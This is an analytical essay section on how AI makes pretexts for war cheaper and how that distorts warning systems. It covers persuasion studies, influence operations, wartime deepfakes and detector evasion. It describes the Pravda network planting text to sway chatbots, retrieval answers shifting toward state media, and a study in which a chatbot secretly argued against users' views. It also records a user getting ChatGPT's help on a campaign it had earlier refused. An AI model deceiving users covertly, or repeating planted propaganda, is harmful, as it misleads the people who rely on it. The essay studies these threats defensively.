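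## Pretexts made with AI and their effect on detection

Language models can classify a minister's speeches and also help write them. A pretext for war may combine an argument, an apparent public outcry and evidence of an incident, such as pictures of a burning border post. AI makes some of the work on each part easier.

| Part of a pretext | Cheaper with AI | Still hard |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Drafts, translations, versions for different audiences | Getting people to read or listen |
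| Public outcry | Comments, profile pictures and life stories for fake accounts | Gaining real followers |
| Evidence of an incident | Images, sound and video | Wreckage, bodies and witnesses that outsiders can examine |

### Machine-written arguments

In 2024 *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* compared articles by real foreign propagandists with articles by GPT-3, an early language model. Inquirer's *AI propaganda as effective as the real thing* gives the results for about 8,200 American adults. Without reading an article, 24.4 percent agreed with the propaganda's claims. Agreement was 47.4 percent after reading the real propaganda and 43.5 percent after reading GPT-3's version, so GPT-3's articles raised agreement about 83 percent as much as the originals did. The AI articles were more persuasive when a person improved the instructions or picked the best ones.

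Dolan (2025) describes research finding that AI increased the output of a Russian-backed website without making its articles less credible or persuasive. Even if AI did make articles slightly weaker, propagandists may accept that in order to publish many more of them.

Chatbots can also argue with people directly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 participants. Some watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for immigration, and others discussed the subject with a chatbot that argued for it. Every model tested changed opinions more than the video did. The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, because the people in the videos could not answer a viewer's objections.

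Chatbots persuade much less in everyday use than in conversations arranged for the purpose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

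The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, those effects would amount to roughly 1 and 21 percentage points.

Part of the difference was because the subject seldom came up. Only 60 percent of the first group had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. If the campaign had no effect on the other 40 percent, its effect on the people it reached was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

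AI probably adds little when a government justifies a war to its own citizens, because its leaders already have speechwriters and can speak on television. It may add more abroad, where the government needs many languages and has fewer outlets of its own.

Video doesn't seem to make a policy argument more persuasive. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) tested different ways of presenting a foreign policy scenario. An AI-made video changed people's policy preferences no more than a long plain text did, and slightly less than a text with AI-made pictures.

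Video may be more effective than text for accusing a person. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a scandal damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Fact-checks reduced the damage. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on another experiment, in which fact-checks did not fully undo the damage. A government that wants a war could try to discredit the enemy's leader this way, though these experiments did not test whether the damage would increase support for an attack.

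### Invented crowds and experts

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, tracks deceptive campaigns by foreign states. EEAS (2026) counted 540 incidents in 2025, of which 147 involved AI, up from 41 the year before. Most of the AI material was low quality, and few real people responded to it. These figures cover only the regions and languages the service monitors.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to write complaints about data centres and electricity bills in the voices of ordinary Americans. The operators also posed as immigrants, students, mothers and clerks to encourage a YouTuber to criticise the United States. OpenAI has an interest in how people see data centres, but it also reported that the campaign failed, with most posts getting little or no response. The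 campaign did not argue for war, but a state could use the same method to invent a crowd of ethnic kin asking for rescue.

A campaign against Japan's prime minister more closely resembled the rhetoric used to justify war. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who took office that month. The plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit a report on what was clearly the same campaign.

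In November Takaichi suggested that Japan might give military help if China attacked Taiwan. An account using the campaign's hashtag then accused her of threatening to start a war with China. A government preparing a claim of self-defence would also present its opponent as the aggressor. But hardly anyone saw the material OpenAI found. The campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views each, and its cartoons on one art website had at most 108.

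A text's audience size depends much more on who posts it than on who wrote it. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, had ChatGPT write seven posts at once. Six of them later appeared on different X accounts. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views for its post, while an account with 827 followers got 57.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian operation that invented the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose "sovereignty index" rated Russia favorably. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The audience was small, but officials could later quote such an institute as though it were independent.

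Reports like these miss a lot, because an AI company can see only how its own models are used. The Chinese user described operations that ran partly on Chinese models installed on the operators' own computers.

### Fake evidence before and during a war

A limited search found no case of a government starting a war based on AI-made evidence. Nearly all the documented fakes from the conflicts of 2025 and 2026 appeared after the fighting had begun, too late to serve as a pretext for starting it.

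After India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, China ran a campaign to hurt sales of French Rafale fighters and promote its own. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a US congressional body, first reported that the campaign had spread AI images of aircraft debris, as IANS's *China behind disinformation campaign after Operation Sindoor* recorded. The commission's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) corrected this to say that the campaign had used mislabelled photographs and video game clips. Even official findings can therefore overstate the use of AI.

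When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, fact-checkers writing for EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, expected fakes but at first found none. Residents had posted so many genuine pictures that there was little need for fake ones. AI-made scenes, including a destroyed Tel Aviv, spread only after Iran fired missiles in return.

AI fakes were far more common in the war that began in February 2026. Copeland, a journalist at BBC Verify, reported that AI videos and false satellite images of the war had drawn hundreds of millions of views, and that many of their makers were trying to make money. Some AI videos were obviously cartoons, which spread an argument without pretending to be evidence. Global Affairs Canada describes an outlet, Explosive Media, that switched in March from Farsi videos to English ones with AI-made Lego-style figures, and reached more people in the West.

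Forgers have used AI to fake victories in Ukraine. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) describes videos that Russian sources used to claim the capture of places Russia had not taken. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Russian military units were making such videos. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported on an AI video from November 2026 that appeared to show damage to the Kerch bridge between Russia and Crimea after a Ukrainian drone attack. A fake attack like that could help to justify escalation, but it could not have been a pretext for starting the war, which was already in its fifth year.

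Fakes probably cluster during wars because millions of people are looking for footage, outsiders find it hard to check, and anyone can profit from it. A government that wants a pretext needs only one or two convincing fakes, and it risks embarrassment if someone exposes them. But the known cases include only exposed fakes, so they would not include a successful one.

A government can also present old footage as new, which is simpler than faking an image with AI. Old footage is free and has none of the flaws that give away an AI image. After a suspected drone incident at an American air base in England on 13 November 2026, people shared a video of red lights in the sky as evidence. Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) found that the footage was older than the incident.

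Still, AI could make staged incidents harder to discover in advance. Germany needed agents and a dead prisoner at Gleiwitz, and the film that American officials warned of in February 2022 would have used corpses and actors. A team that generates its footage with AI needs fewer people, so fewer people can leak the plan.

### When the counts stop meaning much

A content farm can easily distort a detector that counts hostile articles. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 articles published each month about a neighbouring state, or 5 percent, call for force. If a content farm adds 500 more such articles, the share rises to 37 percent, although no official has said anything new. The farm could also hide a real increase. If genuine calls for force rise from 50 to 150 while the farm adds 9,000 harmless articles, the share falls to 1.5 percent.

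Software can easily remove exact copies of an article, but AI can reword each copy. Grouping articles by their claims may still help identify reworded copies, because EEAS found that AI-written texts often follow nearly identical templates across languages.

The counts can also change depending on which outlets let software copy their pages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million state media articles from web data that developers use to train language models. Among the English pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to about 60 percent in late 2024 and 93 percent in 2025. The rise after late 2024 probably happened because independent public broadcasters had blocked the software that collects web pages. A forecaster who used this data without knowing that could mistake the change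 for a surge in propaganda.

### Text planted for machines

Some propaganda seems to be aimed at chatbots. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a new language model, discusses the pro-Russian Pravda network, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In one audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. The audit looked for particular stories, so it can't show how often ordinary users would encounter them. EEAS also says only that the network is suspected of trying to influence AI training data.

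A state can influence chatbots without such a plan. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found in six studies that government control of the media already affects models' answers through their training data. For example, commercial models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers point out that this gives states a stronger reason to use their media to shape models.

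Many chatbots also search for documents before they answer, so recent articles can affect their answers immediately. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li, Haider and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult. The answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and therefore aimed at foreigners. An analyst who asks such a chatbot whether a claim to a border province is well founded could be given the claimant's case as if it were a neutral summary.

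Planted text can also make a false claim appear confirmed. Ten websites may report the same invented attack, a chatbot may summarise their articles, and another site may quote the summary. A monitoring system that counts each of these as independent evidence will overstate the support for the claim.

Blocking known propaganda sites is not enough to prevent this. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained readers labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages according to whether they supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the results that supported one, because mainstream sites also carried these narratives. The best language model had an F1 score of 0.73. If its two error rates were equal, about a quarter of its flags would be wrong and it would miss about a quarter of the propaganda. Smaller models often wrongly labelled articles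 about a narrative as endorsing it.

TildeOpen's developers removed websites under EU sanctions from its training data and filtered Russian texts on certain topics. This makes sense for a chatbot that should give accurate answers, but a warning system needs official propaganda as input because that is what it measures. A better solution is to keep each statement, record who made it, and never treat it as evidence that its contents are true. A model that codes speeches should also run without web search, so that planted articles can't influence its answers about what a minister said.

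Knowing that AI wrote a text may help in detecting a pretext. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines articles from the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516 for evidence that language models wrote them, and which ones. Such evidence can link supposedly independent websites. But AI authorship is weak evidence that a claim is dishonest, because officials can also use AI to draft sincere speeches.

### Governments that know the test

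A government that knows which words a detector counts can use different ones. A limited search found no documented case of leaders rewording speeches to evade a detector. The nearest evidence concerns covert operators. The Chinese team in OpenAI's June 2026 report had studied how Facebook detects coordinated accounts, and planned to keep backups and to separate its accounts' activities. The Russians who promoted the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian.

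The loss could be large. In the invented example, justification rhetoric multiplied the odds of an attack by 4. If half of the attackers who would have used it chose other words, the ratio would fall to 2, and a flagged case would have about a 2 percent chance of attack instead of almost 4. Tests on old speeches would not reveal the drop, because those speakers had no detector to avoid.

Measures of style are the easiest to defeat. An aide could use a language model to restore a president's usual number of "I"s in a speech, or to raise its score for integrative complexity by adding sentences that acknowledge the other side's fears, without changing its case for war.

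Demands and deadlines are harder to disguise, since the opponent and the public have to understand them. A government that leaves them out loses some of the support it wanted from the speech. That loss won't deter leaders who plan a surprise attack, but their speeches may contain little justification anyway. Governments could also manipulate the test in the opposite way, by adding alarming phrases to strengthen a bluff.

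Adaptation creates a problem for researchers, who need to set their questions in advance to run a fair trial. Publishing the questions lets governments prepare for them, but keeping them secret means nobody can check that they stayed the same. One compromise is to publish a digital fingerprint of the questions at the start and the questions themselves at the end, so that anyone could confirm that the two match.

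### Real evidence dismissed as fake

On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of freshly dug graves, and some Iranian opposition accounts abroad said it was AI-generated. Investigators confirmed it was genuine (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*).

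At least one fake picture of the same attack circulated. Atkinson (2026) reported in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* that an image of wrapped bodies at the school contained duplicated figures. Fakes of real events are especially harmful because exposing them can make people doubt that the event happened.

Leaders can benefit from this doubt by calling true reports false, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. The Cipher Brief cites research published in 2025 in which such false denials raised support for politicians accused of wrongdoing, mainly when people read about the scandal rather than watched a video of it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the war in Sudan, warns that mistaking genuine recordings for deepfakes can make people sceptical of true evidence in general.

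The same doubt makes it harder to prevent a war by exposing a pretext. Genuine footage of soldiers staging an incident might not convince anyone, and a country that had really been attacked might struggle to prove it. People may also ignore warnings meant for them. In June 2025, according to Alimardani and Rigot, many Iranians distrusted Israeli notices of coming strikes, while AI-made alerts and forged official messages added to the confusion.

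### Evidence that is harder to fake

An analyst can avoid most of the anonymous material by giving more weight to statements that a government can't disown. Threats in the *People's Daily*, for instance, were a better guide to Chinese flights near Taiwan than those in lesser outlets. Official and state-controlled sources made up only 9.5 percent of the most active channels that EEAS mapped, so leaving out the rest would remove a great deal of material. But an analyst who did so could miss a covert campaign to prepare the public before any official speaks, so it is better to count the anonymous material separately than to discard it.

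A picture's provenance record can show which device or program made the file and who has edited it since. Some AI tools also add a hidden watermark. In March 2026 the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper with links to the Iranian state, shared a satellite image of supposed damage to an American radar site in Qatar. According to TechBriefly (2026), Google's watermark detector showed that someone had created or altered the image with one of the company's AI tools. The original image, from a year earlier, showed an American base in Bahrain.

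A missing watermark proves much less than a detected one. PolitiFact notes that users can crop out visible watermarks, and many programs add none. Suppose an image has an even chance of being fake, and half of all fakes carry a watermark that software can find. If the software finds nothing, the chance that the image is fake falls only to one in three.

Provenance records also can't show whether a scene was staged. A modern camera could have produced an authentic record of the dead prisoner at Gleiwitz. To find out what happened, outside investigators have to visit the place, speak to witnesses and compare the official account with satellite pictures or radar data. This takes days or weeks, so it helps only if other governments wait for the findings before accepting the official account.

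AI does little to reduce the cost of moving an army, which is another reason for analysts to track military preparations alongside rhetoric. But forgers can fake pictures of those preparations, as the *Tehran Times* image shows. Analysts should get satellite images directly from the companies that took them, preferably from more than one, rather than from social media.

### When the alarm becomes the pretext

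A government can cite a warning system's alarm to justify striking first. A limited search found no case of this involving a forecasting model. But claims that an enemy is about to attack are an old kind of pretext, and the separatist leaders in Donbas made such a claim in February 2022. Intelligence services also issue public alarms that serve their governments' purposes. According to EEAS, Russia's foreign intelligence service falsely alleged in 2025 that the EU and NATO were backing plots to destabilise Moldova, Serbia and Georgia.

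A percentage from a computer model could make such a claim sound more scientific than it is. Officials could inflate a threat by choosing which speeches go into the model and what threshold triggers an alarm, then keeping the false-alarm rate secret.

Even an alarm raised in good faith is a very bad reason to attack. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, a government that struck first in every flagged case would start 198 needless wars to prevent 8 attacks. If satellite pictures raised the chance of an attack to 47 percent, more than half of its strikes would still hit states that were not about to attack.

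The traditional legal test is also much stricter. After the burning of the *Caroline* in 1837, the American secretary of state Daniel Webster argued that self-defence requires a need so immediate and overwhelming that it leaves no time to deliberate. Even a 47 percent chance of an attack at some point in the next year would not meet that test. Lawyers disagree about whether the UN Charter allows any force before an attack begins.

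Two states' warning systems could also set off each other's alarms. If one state responds to an alarm by moving troops and warning its public, a neighbour's system will count both actions as signs of an attack. The neighbour may then respond in the same way, giving each government new evidence for its fears even if neither planned a war. A third state could start this cycle by planting hostile text that appears to come from one of them.

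People who run such a system can reduce the danger by publishing its false-alarm rate with every warning and recommending only reversible steps, such as buying more satellite pictures, sending observers or offering talks. Applying the same test to every government, including their own, would also help, because a leader who cited a warning about a neighbour would then have to explain the score for his own speeches.
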